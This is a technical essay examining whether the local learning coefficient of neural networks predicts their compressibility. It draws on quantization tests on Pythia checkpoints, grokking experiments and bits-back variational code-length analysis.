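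Between steps 70,000 and 143,000, the damage from 8-bit rounding, measured in nats, grew about sevenfold, and the damage from 4-bit rounding grew about seventeenfold. Armstrong nevertheless describes 8-bit rounding as immune and concludes that the problem is specific to the 16 levels of the 4-bit grid. The 8-bit damage is small mainly because the grid is fine. Across the same range of values, an 8-bit grid has 254 steps and a 4-bit grid has 15, so by the rounding formula, the 4-bit damage should be up to (254/15)² ≈ 290 times larger. The factor should be somewhat lower here, because each 8-bit grid spans a whole row of weights and each 4-bit grid spans only 128. At the last checkpoint it is about 230. A general increase in curvature could therefore account for much of the pattern at both precisions. Armstrong argues that a flat minimum doesn't guarantee safe rounding, but reports no measurements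 of curvature.

Outliers among the weights may have contributed to the early rise in n_q*, especially in the version that sets the clip range to the largest weight, but they can't explain the later collapse. Armstrong measured excess kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. It climbed from 1.2 to 27.9 by about step 87,000, over nearly the same steps as the LLC study. It then fell to 3.3 at the end of training, and n_q* collapsed during this fall.

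Armstrong then tried to influence the collapse by restarting training from step 70,000 under different schedules, with three random seeds for each. After 30,000 more steps, the runs on the original schedule had an average 4-bit gap of only 12.3%, compared with 47.0% in the original model at the same step. The restarted runs processed about 8,000 tokens per step instead of two million, so they didn't reproduce the collapse and are weak evidence about its cause.

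Raising the learning rate back to its maximum every 10,000 steps widened the gap to 16.7%. The final measurement comes at the end of a cycle, just after the rate has fallen from its maximum to its minimum, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw quantization error jump under the same condition. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the finding that high learning rates help. Short bursts at five times the maximum rate, separated by phases at lower rates, reduced the gap in the lower-rate phases to 5.3%, compared with 7.7% for the original schedule over the same steps. However, they also produced a much worse model, with a full-precision perplexity of 76 instead of 44 at the end.

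### Whether the schedule works through λ

Defenders of the LLC can reply that the learning rate isn't a rival to λ at all. A high learning rate may steer training towards simpler solutions with a lower coefficient, which then tolerate coarser rounding. Lau and colleagues have evidence for the first half of this chain. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and varied one setting at a time:

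- the learning rate, from 0.005 to 0.2, with batches of 512 images, for 30,000 steps;
- the batch size, from 16 to 1,024, at a learning rate of 0.01, for 100,000 steps;
- momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, from 0 to 0.9, at a learning rate of 0.05, for 20,000 steps.

Each configuration was repeated with five random seeds, and the LLC was estimated at regular intervals, using the same sampler settings within each set. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't have shown these differences. Penalising large weights also lowered λ̂. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to seek wide regions of low loss, found solutions with lower LLC estimates than ordinary gradient descent did.

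The direction matches the quantization results, in which higher learning rates reduced the damage from rounding. But Lau and colleagues didn't compress these networks, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues didn't estimate the LLC of theirs, so the argument combines two experiments on very different models. Lau and colleagues also compared separate runs at different fixed rates rather than lowering the rate within a run.

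The trace could produce the same pattern, since larger learning rates reduced it too. In the ResNet18 runs, with a step size of 2 × 10^−7 and 3,000 steps, directions with curvature well below 0.4 do not reach equilibrium, and their contributions are still proportional to their curvature. If the network has many such directions, λ̂ again behaves partly like a trace. If the chains were long enough to reach equilibrium, the ResNet18 settings would distinguish the trace from λ much better than the Pythia ones. For 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, and γ is 1, so under the quadratic formula a direction would contribute half its full value at a curvature of only 0.0002.

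### Rescaling the weights

The last alternative is the choice of coordinates, since different weights can give the same function. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so dividing its input by 10 divides its output by 10. If all the weights and biases of one ReLU layer are divided by 10 and the weights of the next layer are multiplied by 10, the network computes the same function. The true λ also stays the same, because this rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss.

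The rescaling can greatly change the critical quantization level. Suppose that the largest weight in each layer is 0.9 and that the first layer needs a grid spacing of 0.1. A shared grid then has 9 steps on each side of zero, which gives n_q = 20. After the rescaling, the largest weight is 0.09 in the first layer and 9 in the second, and the first layer needs a spacing of 0.01. The shared grid now needs 900 steps on each side, which gives n_q = 1,802. Using a separate scale for each layer would remove this difference.

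Rescaling the weights can change the estimate λ̂ even when it leaves λ unchanged, because the pull towards w* depends on distance in weight space. Take two layers that each have 100 directions of curvature 1, so that λ = 100. Shrinking the first layer's weights tenfold multiplies its curvatures by 100, and enlarging the second layer's weights tenfold divides its curvatures by 100. At the Pythia settings, the quadratic formula gives an estimate of about 9 before the rescaling and 45 afterwards. The rescaling raises both λ̂ and n_q* without changing the function or λ. If the scales of a network's layers diverged during training, that alone could produce a positive relation between λ̂ and n_q*.

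Lau and colleagues rescaled a small ReLU network and found that λ̂ stayed constant, up to sampling error, as the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. They set the sampler's step size for each layer by hand to match the rescaling, which undoes the rescaling for the gradient steps but not for the pull towards w*. They note that in practice the sampler would have to learn the step sizes. The RMSProp variant used for Pythia adapts them too little. When weights shrink tenfold, their gradients grow tenfold, and RMSProp cuts their step size (η in the sampler's update rule) to a tenth, but matching the rescaling would require cutting it to a hundredth.

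The ReLU rescaling isn't exact in Pythia's feed-forward layers because they use a smooth activation function. But its attention heads allow a similar change, because multiplying the value weights and biases by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves the head's output the same. Anyone can check from the published weights whether the relative scale of the value and output weights shifts during training.

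### Rotating the weights

Rotation is another way to rewrite a network without changing its function. If one linear map follows another, as in W2·W1·x, replacing W2 with W2Qᵀ and W1 with QW1 leaves the product unchanged for any rotation Q. Methods such as QuaRot, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues cite among the common strategies for preserving performance under quantization, use such rotations to remove outliers. For example, a rotation can turn a column of 16 weights, one equal to 1 and the rest 0, into a column in which every entry is 1/4 or −1/4. The largest weight falls from 1 to 0.25, so a grid with the same spacing needs only about a quarter as many levels.

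A rotation changes neither the Hessian trace nor the distance from w*. An ideal sampler would therefore return the same λ̂ before and after, while n_q* could fall considerably if the rotation narrowed the clip range. The RMSProp variant might still give a different λ̂ in a short run, because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Rotation shows more cleanly than rescaling that λ̂ alone can't determine how many bits a given grid needs. At best, λ̂ predicts n_q* among networks whose weights follow similar conventions, as checkpoints from one training run probably do.

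### Tests that rescaling does not affect

Two of the compression tests on Pythia are immune to rescaling. Relative noise gives each weight an error proportional to its size, which raises a quadratic loss by ½σ² Σ H_ii w_i², where H_ii is the curvature along weight i. Shrinking a weight tenfold multiplies its curvature by 100 and divides its square by 100, so the product stays the same. Truncated SVD is unaffected because multiplying a matrix by a constant multiplies all its singular values equally, and the same terms survive the truncation. (The stable rank that Xu uses to predict compression damage, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, has the same property.)

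| Test | What sets the damage | Does rescaling change it? | Result in Pythia as λ̂ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to a shared grid | r² tr H, if the loss is quadratic | Yes | n_q* rises |
| Absolute noise | tr H, if the loss is quadratic | Yes | No simple trend |
| Relative noise | Σ H_ii w_i², if the loss is quadratic | No | Critical noise mostly falls |
| Truncated SVD | The terms removed from each matrix | No | Critical fraction mostly rises |

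In both tests that rescaling can't affect, the networks mostly became less compressible as λ̂ rose. A shift in scale between layers may therefore exaggerate the trend in n_q*, but it can't be the only reason later checkpoints are less compressible. The relative noise result shows that the loss became more sensitive to proportional changes in the weights, and neither the trace nor the size of the weights measures that sensitivity by itself.

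## When two solutions fit the training data equally well, is the one with the lower coefficient more compressible?

The Pythia checkpoints with lower estimates also had higher loss, so comparing them can't isolate what λ adds to the loss as a measure of complexity. Comparing two solutions with the same loss is a sharper test. The leading terms of their total code length, nL + λ log n, then differ only in λ, so the solution with the lower coefficient should compress further.

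Grokking produces two solutions that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a small network learns addition modulo 97. Given two numbers from 0 to 96, it must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. Researchers train it on a fraction of the 9,409 possible pairs. It soon gets every training pair right but fails on the rest, because it has only memorized the answers. Often thousands of steps later, its accuracy on unseen pairs jumps to nearly 100%, although the training loss was already close to zero.

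The two solutions have about the same loss only on the training pairs. On all pairs, the memorizing network has a much higher loss and may not be at a minimum. Lau and colleagues define λ at a minimum of the loss on the true distribution, so estimates for grokking networks use the loss on the training set instead. These estimates describe the volume of nearby weights that fit the training set almost as well.

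### Compressed size during grokking

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far a network's weights can be compressed at each stage. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the pairs. At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest file that preserved the training loss to within a tolerance ε:

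1. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing Δ.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest singular values until they add up to a share τ of the total. Store the truncated form if it takes fewer numbers than the matrix.
3. Round all the stored numbers to multiples of Δ.
4. Reject the result if the training loss has changed by ε or more.
5. Otherwise compress it with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and record the size.

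An optimizer searches over values of τ and Δ, and the size of the smallest accepted file counts as the network's complexity. bzip2 uses fewer bits for common values instead of a fixed number per weight, so thousands of weights that round to zero take up little space.

In the regularized networks, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the network generalized. Without regularization, it rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalized. The main results use a tolerance of 1 nat, which is generous because the typical probability of a correct answer can fall to about 37% if the loss starts near zero. But the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

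The regularization in these runs combined weight decay, random noise in the weights and a penalty on spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread. This penalty favors the same low-rank structure that step 2 uses, so it probably exaggerates the fall. When DeMoss and colleagues trained networks with weight decay alone and measured them by rounding without truncation, the rise and fall was no longer visible for addition and subtraction. Running bzip2 on the raw weights gave an almost flat curve for every network, because most of the file is random detail left over from initialization and training.

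DeMoss and colleagues also fitted a curve of the form a log ε + b to the compressed size of the finished networks. The volume law predicts the same form, with λ extra bits for each halving of ε. The fitted slope would equal λ only if the code used all the available volume, which rounding to a grid doesn't do. Still, comparing the slopes before and after generalization would come closer to the definition of λ than comparing file sizes at one tolerance.

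### Complexity without a loss tolerance

Block decomposition estimates complexity from the patterns in the weights. Researchers built its table of patterns by running very many small Turing machines (simple idealized computers) and counting how often each pattern of zeros and ones came out. A pattern with frequency f has an estimated complexity of −log2 f bits. The table covers only blocks up to 4 by 4, so the method cuts a larger pattern into blocks. For each distinct block, it adds the block's complexity and log2 of the number of times the block occurs, and then it sums these totals.

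*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) extended this to ordinary weights. They round each weight to an integer with a fixed number of bits, usually eight. The leading bits of all the weights form one pattern of zeros and ones, the next bits form another, and so on. They apply block decomposition to each pattern, add the results, and divide the total by the value for random weights.

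They tested the measure on a network with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 97 with half of all input pairs. Training error reached zero within a few epochs (passes through the data), and validation loss reached zero after about 1,000. The complexity stayed high until the validation loss reached zero, then fell and kept falling. They don't describe an initial rise like the one DeMoss and colleagues found.

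The tolerance probably explains the difference. A newly initialized network makes almost uniform predictions, and so does a network whose weights are all zero. DeMoss and colleagues' procedure can therefore discard nearly everything in a new network, so the compressed size starts small and can grow during memorization. Block decomposition does not use the loss, so it gives random initial weights the highest complexity even though they encode nothing about the task.

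For the same reason, this measure can disagree with compression tests that do check the loss. In four Pythia models with 70 million to one billion weights, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that the complexity of the leading bits stayed nearly flat at first and fell late in training. Urdshals and colleagues, by contrast, found that the critical quantization level rose with λ̂ over most of the range they studied. Outliers might explain some of this disagreement. A few very large weights stretch the rounding range, so most other weights share the same leading bits, which lowers the measured complexity, but on a shared grid the same outliers make a network harder to round. In 100 trained image models, the median complexity of the leading bits was 35% of the value for random weights without clipping, and 89% when the largest 0.1% of weights were clipped.

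Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, used block decomposition to estimate the complexity of a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They first replaced each weight with its quartile number within its layer. Shrinking a whole layer uniformly leaves these numbers unchanged, so it can't lower the complexity score. The score stayed flat during memorization, dropped steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. This is good evidence that the weights became more regular, but a network reduced to quartiles may no longer do arithmetic, so the score isn't the length of a working description.

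The same paper introduces a simplified learning machine in which complexity and the learning coefficient fall together. It uses half the number of nonzero weights as a stand-in for λ, which gives p²/2 for the memorizing solution and p/2 for the generalizing one, or about 4,700 and 49 for p = 97. Its description length is a fixed number of bits per nonzero weight, so it is proportional to this stand-in by construction. Zhang and colleagues present the machine as an illustration rather than a derivation from real training.

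### Estimates of the coefficient during grokking

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) made the first estimates for modular addition in a hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They found that λ̂ grows linearly with p in networks that generalize. One commenter could not tell from the early part of the curve where generalization begins. The estimate rose more steeply there, but the falling training loss could explain that.

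*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* repeats the experiment on a larger scale, with 500 networks of the same design trained on 40% of the pairs for p = 53. For the 168 networks that grokked, the paper estimates λ before and after the transition, using 500 sampling steps, a step size of 0.003 and γ = 5. It then tests whether the change in free energy, which combines the loss with λ̂ log n, predicts how long a network takes to generalize. The fitted line has the expected slope but a low R², so changes in λ̂ explain little of the delay, at least as used in this formula.

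*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracks λ̂ throughout training. Its networks have one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their inputs, and they train with squared error on 40% of the pairs for p = 53. The sampler uses nβ = 30, γ = 5 and three chains, each with 100 steps of burn-in and 600 recorded draws. On average over 100 random seeds, λ̂ rose to a peak and then declined while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. The hypothesis requires this decline, but the average doesn't show that λ̂ fell in every run.

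The study also measured the Hessian trace, which rose and fell with λ̂ until the end of the transition. After that, λ̂ kept declining to a plateau while the trace began to rise, so for these networks λ̂ isn't just a rescaled trace. At nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a direction gets half its full weight in the quadratic formula at a curvature of 0.17, compared with 10 at the Pythia settings, so the estimate can come closer to counting directions.

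### What the exact formulas give

The basin study also derives λ for networks of this kind, with K neurons and modulus p. For the memorizing solution, it treats the first layer as frozen at its random initial values, so only the output weights are trained. Then λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For a generalizing solution whose neurons all do different things, λ = K(3p − 1)/2. If only some of the neurons are distinct, the paper replaces K with the number of distinct neurons.

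| Solution, for p = 53 and K = 1,024 | λ |
|---|---|
| Memorizing, first layer frozen | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalizing, 1,024 distinct neurons | 80,896 |
| Generalizing, 343 distinct neurons | 27,097 |
| Generalizing, 35 distinct neurons | 2,765 |

Taken at face value, the standard formula gives the generalizing solution a coefficient about 3 to 29 times as large as the memorizing one. The order is certain to reverse only if the trained network uses 35 or fewer distinct neurons, and it can reverse only if that number is below about a third of the width. The paper notes that real solutions may fall below the standard value, but finds that the final λ̂ grows in proportion to the width, so wider networks don't simply add idle neurons to a fixed small solution.

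The comparison is unfair because the memorizing formula leaves out all the first-layer weights. The generalizing value is also too large to apply to the loss that the sampler uses. The 1,123 training pairs have 53 outputs each, which can constrain at most 59,519 directions in weight space, so λ is at most about 29,760 at a typical minimum of the training loss. For the other rows, replacing K with the number of distinct neurons ignores idle neurons, which can still raise the loss when their weights move away from zero. We can't tell from the formulas which solution has the lower coefficient, so the evidence for a fall comes from the estimates.

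A footnote in the study of 500 networks describes a case with the opposite order. On a sine-wave regression problem, a wide network meant to memorize had a lower λ̂ than a linear model built on the right frequencies. The models have different architectures, so the result is a reason not to compare λ̂ across architectures, as is the lookup-table example of Lau and colleagues.

### Do the two curves fall together?

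Timing is easiest to compare in experiments with many seeds. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tracked the effective rank of weight matrices, defined as the exponential of their spectral entropy. A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has effective rank k. Effective rank indicates how much truncation could compress the matrix, though it isn't a code length.

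They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. All 29 that grokked had memorized the training set within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of the feed-forward input matrix began to fall when test accuracy was around 34% on average. It fell fastest about 900 steps after the model reached 95%, regardless of when that happened.

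They also trained networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons and squared error, much like those in the basin study but with 128 neurons. In these networks, the effective rank rose slightly during the transition. It didn't begin to fall until about 6,400 steps after the network reached 95% test accuracy, and by the end of training it had dropped about 10%.

| Source | Network | Measure | While memorizing | Around generalization |
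|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMoss and colleagues | Transformers, 1 or 2 layers | Compressed size | Rises to a peak | Falls |
| Bakhtiarifard and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Block decomposition | Stays high | Falls once validation loss is zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | Transformer, 48 layers | Block decomposition of quartiles | Stays high | Drops steeply |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Transformer, 1 layer | Effective rank | Falls to a plateau under weight decay | Falls fastest just after |
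| Mehendale and Chopra | One hidden layer, squaring | Effective rank | Rises slightly | Falls much later |
| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* | One hidden layer, squaring | λ̂ | Rises to a peak | Falls, then levels off |

Compressed size and λ̂ both peak before generalization is complete and then fall. This broad pattern supports the hypothesis, but the two quantities were measured in different networks. The closest match in architecture and loss is between the two kinds of squaring network, where λ̂ fell during the transition but effective rank did not. That may be because effective rank misses other ways to shorten a description. For example, the input weights of a generalizing neuron tend to follow a cosine wave, so a code could store the wave's frequency instead of every weight.

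The choice of tolerance can also make the measured compressed size fall. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many leading directions of the squaring network's first layer they had to keep. To preserve 99% of test accuracy, they needed about 110 of 128 shortly before the network reached 95% accuracy and 65 by step 20,000. To keep the outputs within 10% of their original values, they needed about 122 both before the transition and at step 20,000. The network had become more confident, so its outputs could change more before an answer flipped. A tolerance on cross-entropy has a similar weakness, because a loss near zero can hide large differences in confidence. This effect could explain some of the fall in compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues found, but probably not all of it, because in the one-layer transformers the count based on outputs also fell during the transition, from 27–53 directions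 per matrix to 8–13.

### A comparison on the same networks

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, measured compressibility and λ̂ on the same trained networks and found no relationship between them. The networks had one hidden layer and trained on 70% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. The researchers kept the data, architecture and regularization the same, and scaled the initial weights up or down to make some networks grok and others learn steadily.

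They measured compressibility by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero. They defined it as 1/(1 − a), where a is the test accuracy averaged over all pruning fractions from 0 to 1. A network that keeps 100% accuracy until it has lost 80% of its weights, and then drops to 0%, has a compressibility of 5. Both groups of networks learned the same wave-like features, but some of those that learned steadily were far more compressible. In these, compressibility rose in proportion to the final training loss but had no correlation with the test loss.

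This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it goes against the hypothesis, but the test is limited. All the networks had learned the task, so the comparison doesn't include a memorizing solution, where the difference in λ might be much larger. Their training losses differed, and pruning to a target accuracy has the confidence problem described above. Pruning also depends on the coordinates, because a solution spread evenly over many weights has few small ones to remove, whatever its coefficient.

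Manning-Coe and colleagues also found that compressibility spiked just after the network generalized and then declined. In the basin study, λ̂ kept falling after generalization. If the same happened in a single network, the two measures would agree during the transition but not after it. The spike may partly reflect confidence, since the number of directions Mehendale and Chopra needed to preserve accuracy also rose again, from a low of 65 to 89.

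### Weight decay

Most of these networks train with weight decay, which could lower both λ̂ and the description length even if λ and description length are unrelated. Suppose an idle neuron has input weight w1 and output weight w2 = 0, with K = w1²w2², and weight decay shrinks w1 from 1 to 0.1. The network's function stays the same, and λ is 1/2 at both points. But the curvature in the w2 direction falls from 2 to 0.02, and with the basin study's settings, the quadratic formula's value for λ̂ falls from 0.46 to 0.05. An error in w2 can also be ten times as large for the same increase in K, so a sender can save 3.3 bits on w2.

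Weight decay also erases the random initial weights. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, it multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, which leaves 2% of the initial value after 4,000 steps. This alone lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later generalized. After step 4,000, the rank fell by a further 60% on average in the networks that grokked, but by only 15% to 23% in seven that memorized under weight decay and never generalized. Weight decay therefore can't account for most of the later drop in the networks that grokked.

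Low rank doesn't guarantee generalization either. When Mehendale and Chopra penalized large singular values in the squaring network from the start, its effective rank was 79 at step 11,500, compared with 116 without the penalty, but it took about 3,500 steps longer to generalize.

DeMoss and colleagues' unregularized networks never generalized, so their experiments can't separate generalization from regularization. Mehendale and Chopra's squaring networks can separate them, because they generalized without weight decay at about step 12,700, slightly earlier than with strong weight decay. Running DeMoss and colleagues' compression procedure and the LLC sampler on the same checkpoints of such a network, alongside controls trained on random labels, would show whether the two measures fall together without weight decay.

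Late checkpoints would be the most informative if λ̂ again declines there while the Hessian trace rises. The compressed size should keep shrinking if description length follows λ, but the network should need a finer quantization grid if curvature determines how much damage rounding does.

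## Do variational and bits-back weight codes follow the coefficient?

Bits-back codes don't use a rounding grid, so they avoid the problems that make the critical quantization level depend on curvature and outliers. The length of an ideal bits-back code follows λ log n when the dataset is large. But nobody can compute the ideal code for a large network, and the approximations people compute can have a much larger coefficient than λ.

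### Sending a random draw

In the scheme of Hinton and van Camp, training produces a distribution Q over the weights, for instance a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The sender and receiver also agree in advance on a distribution P, the prior. The transmission then has four steps:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw precise weights from Q, to within a very fine tolerance t.
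2. The sender transmits these weights with a code built on P, which takes −log2 t − log2 P(w) bits for each weight w.
3. The sender transmits the data, encoded with the drawn weights.
4. The receiver, who now has all the data, reruns the sender's learning algorithm and obtains Q. From Q and the drawn weights, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. There are −log2 t − log2 Q(w) of them for each weight.

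The random bits can hold a second message that the sender wanted to transmit anyway, so they don't count towards the cost of the first. The tolerance t cancels, and the average net cost is

KL(Q‖P) + the expected cost of the data under weights drawn from Q,

where KL(Q‖P) is the average of log Q(w)/P(w) over draws from Q.

Take one weight whose prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose Q is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and t is 2^−20, about a millionth. Transmitting the drawn weight takes 21.5 bits on average, and the receiver recovers 18.7 random bits, which leaves a net cost of 2.8 bits. The formula for two normal distributions gives the same answer directly:

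KL = ln(σ_P/σ_Q) + (σ_Q² − σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²) / (2σ_P²) = ln 10 − 0.37 = 1.93 nats, or 2.8 bits.

A wider Q would shorten the code for the weight and lengthen the code for the data. If the loss has curvature h along this weight, noise of variance σ_Q² adds nhσ_Q²/2 nats to the code length of n data points. The total is smallest when the variance is 1/(1 + nh), so a standard deviation of 0.1 is best when nh = 99. With four times as much data, the best standard deviation is about half as large and the weight takes about one more bit. This is half a bit per doubling of n, which matches λ = 1/2 for one curved direction. If a weight has no effect on the loss, the sender can leave its distribution equal to the prior, and the weight then adds nothing to the code length. On a uniform grid, such a weight takes as many bits as any other.

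The same KL term appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Yang and colleagues use the bits-back argument to interpret the term as a code length there too.

### The shortest bits-back code

Honkela and Valpola show that for any Q, the net length equals

−log p(data) + KL(Q‖posterior).

Here p(data) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over weights drawn from the prior. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero when Q is the Bayesian posterior, so the shortest bits-back code has length −log p(data), which is Watanabe's free energy. Its leading terms beyond the code length of the data under the best weights are λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, the same as in the two-part theorem. No grid or list of distributions is necessary, and the shape of the low-loss region doesn't matter.

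This λ belongs to the whole region that the prior covers. The prior has to stay close to w* for the code to give the local coefficient of a trained network. Under a wide prior, solutions the network never uses, such as copies with the hidden units in a different order, also shorten the code. Honkela and Valpola consider the length under an approximate Q more practical because it reflects the weights that training found.

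Variational methods minimize the code length within a manageable family of distributions. The usual family is the factorized Gaussian, which gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others.

### What a factorized Gaussian costs

For K = w1²w2², which has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, using a factorized Gaussian instead of the exact posterior adds little code length. Suppose the prior on each weight is standard normal and the excess code length for the data is nK nats. With a million data points, the total excess code length is 7.8 bits for the exact posterior and 9.7 for the best factorized Gaussian. With 10^12 data points, the lengths are 16.9 and 19.7 bits. Both grow as (1/2) log n to leading order. The factorized Gaussian can't cover the curved arms of the low-loss region, so it misses the log log n saving, as the box code did on the unit square.

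In larger networks the leading coefficient itself can change. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, write the variational code length as λ_vfe log n plus smaller terms, where λ_vfe is never less than λ. They list exact values of λ for a network with H hidden units that computes

b1 tanh(a1x) + … + bH tanh(aHx)

when the correct output is always zero. For small weights, each unit contributes roughly a_h·b_h·x. Under the exact posterior, one unit can contribute 0.5x and another −0.5x, and the two nearly cancel. If the weights are independent, their random errors add up instead of cancelling, so every product a_h·b_h has to be close to zero separately. Each unit then costs (1/2) log n, which gives λ_vfe = H/2.

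| Hidden units | Weights d | λ | λ_vfe for a factorized Gaussian | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 1.93 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.53 | 25 | 50 |
| 115 | 230 | 5.36 | 57.5 | 115 |
| 280 | 560 | 8.36 | 140 | 280 |

In the largest network, doubling the dataset adds 140 bits to the factorized code but only about 8 to the ideal one. Hinton and van Camp knew that their cost overestimates the information in weights with correlated noise, but they expected minimizing it to push the noise towards independence and so reduce the overestimate. In the tanh network that doesn't help, because 140 is already the coefficient of the best independent distribution.

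The variational coefficient can also stay the same when λ should change. In *Variational Approximation Error in Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Hayashi (2018) studied a model that approximates a table of counts by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries. The model is singular, though not a neural network, and its variational coefficient is known exactly. For a 10-by-10 table and an inner dimension of 5, it has 100 parameters, but the true table may have an inner dimension (rank) of only 1. The table below evaluates Hayashi's formulas for two gamma priors. The prior with shape 0.25 puts much more of its probability near zero than the other.

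| Prior shape | True rank | Variational coefficient | Upper bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 30 | 14.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 50 | 47.5 |

With shape 1, the variational coefficient is d/2 = 50 for both ranks, the value for a regular model, so to leading order the code is no shorter when the truth is simpler. With shape 0.25, the coefficient falls when the rank is low, but it is still at least twice λ. Whether a variational code is shorter for a simpler solution therefore depends on the prior as well as on the family of distributions.

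A better family can in principle close the gap. Hironaka's theorem gives coordinates in which K is a product of powers. Wei and Lau prove that when m = 1, a product of suitable distributions in those coordinates gives a code whose length is within a bounded distance of the ideal, though their proof replaces the random training data with its average. Finding the coordinates is infeasible for nearly all networks, so they trained a normalizing flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple starting distribution, to approximate them. They tested it on networks with up to 560 weights. In linear and ReLU networks, small flows gave clearly shorter codes when they started from the distributions the theory suggests than when they started from a Gaussian. In tanh networks, the Gaussian start was sometimes better.

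A shorter variational code doesn't guarantee better predictions. Under the exact posterior, λ governs both the code length and the expected error on new data. Under an approximation, the two have different coefficients. Wei and Lau cite an analysis of linear networks by Nakajima and Watanabe (2007) in which either coefficient can be larger. In some of Wei and Lau's tanh experiments, the distribution with the longer code predicted better.

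### From the LLC estimate to a code length

There is a direct way to get from λ̂ to a code length without choosing a family for Q. Write b for nβ, and let φ(w) be a fixed prior around w*, such as a normal distribution with variance 1/γ in every direction. This is the same pull towards w* that the LLC sampler uses. Define

F(b) = −ln ∫ e^(−bK(w)) φ(w) dw.

If K is the excess loss on the n data points being sent, then F(n) is the excess length of the ideal bits-back code under this prior, in nats. When b is zero, the integral is 1 and F is 0. Differentiating F gives the average excess loss among weights drawn at that b, an identity that Cai states for the log of the marginal likelihood. The LLC estimate is b times the same average, so the derivative of F is λ̂(b)/b, and

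F(n) = ∫ λ̂(b) db/b, from b = 0 to n.

The excess code length is the area under the curve of λ̂ against log b, so a single estimate of λ̂ gives only the slope of the code length at one temperature.

For one quadratic direction with curvature h, λ̂(b) is ½bh/(bh + γ), and the integral is

½ ln(1 + nh/γ).

With h = 10, γ = 300 and n = 10^6, this comes to 5.2 nats, or 7.5 bits. Urdshals and colleagues used b = 30 for Pythia. At that setting, the estimate for this direction is 0.25, and the area up to that point is 0.35 nats. Almost all of the code length comes from larger values of b, where they took no estimates.

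This can change which of two networks looks simpler. The earlier example compared two checkpoints that λ̂ ranks in the wrong order. One has 1,000 directions of curvature 100, and the other has 50,000 directions of curvature 0.1. The table also gives their code lengths.

| | 1,000 directions, h = 100 | 50,000 directions, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True λ | 500 | 25,000 |
| λ̂ at b = 30 | 455 | 248 |
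| Excess code length at n = 30 | 1,199 nats | 249 nats |
| Excess code length at n = 10^6 | 6,358 nats | 145,303 nats |

The estimate at b = 30 gives the same order as the code lengths for 30 data points. Above roughly 290 data points, the order of the code lengths reverses and matches that of the true coefficients. A low estimate at a high temperature therefore indicates a short description of a small dataset, but not necessarily of the full training set.

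To compute the whole integral, an experimenter would have to run the sampler at many values of b, with γ fixed, and wait for equilibrium each time. Cai's variance identity is a less computationally demanding way to check whether λ̂ has levelled off. The rate at which λ̂ changes with ln b equals λ̂ minus b² times the variance of the loss along the chain. For the direction with h = 10 at the Pythia settings, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.125, so the estimate is still climbing. Evaluating the loss on small batches adds noise that inflates the measured variance. After 40 passes through the data in Cai's MNIST experiments, that noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance. Cai removes it by evaluating the loss several times at the same weights and subtracting the spread among those evaluations.

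### The centre of the prior

F(n) is not yet the length of a usable code. Its prior is centred on the trained weights w*, which the receiver doesn't know. If the prior is centred on zero instead, the quadratic direction costs an additional

½w*² / (1/(nh) + 1/γ) nats,

which is close to γw*²/2 when there is plenty of data. For w* = 0.5 and γ = 300, that is 37.5 nats on top of the original 5.2. A wider prior is much better here. With γ = 1, the total is 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits.

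Small weights each add less to the code length, but a network has many of them. At γ = 300, a weight of 0.02 adds 0.06 nats. If a billion weights of that size all had to stay near their trained values, they would add 60 million nats, far more than any plausible difference due to Pythia's learning coefficient estimates of a few hundred. Weights that don't affect the loss add nothing, since they can stay at the prior.

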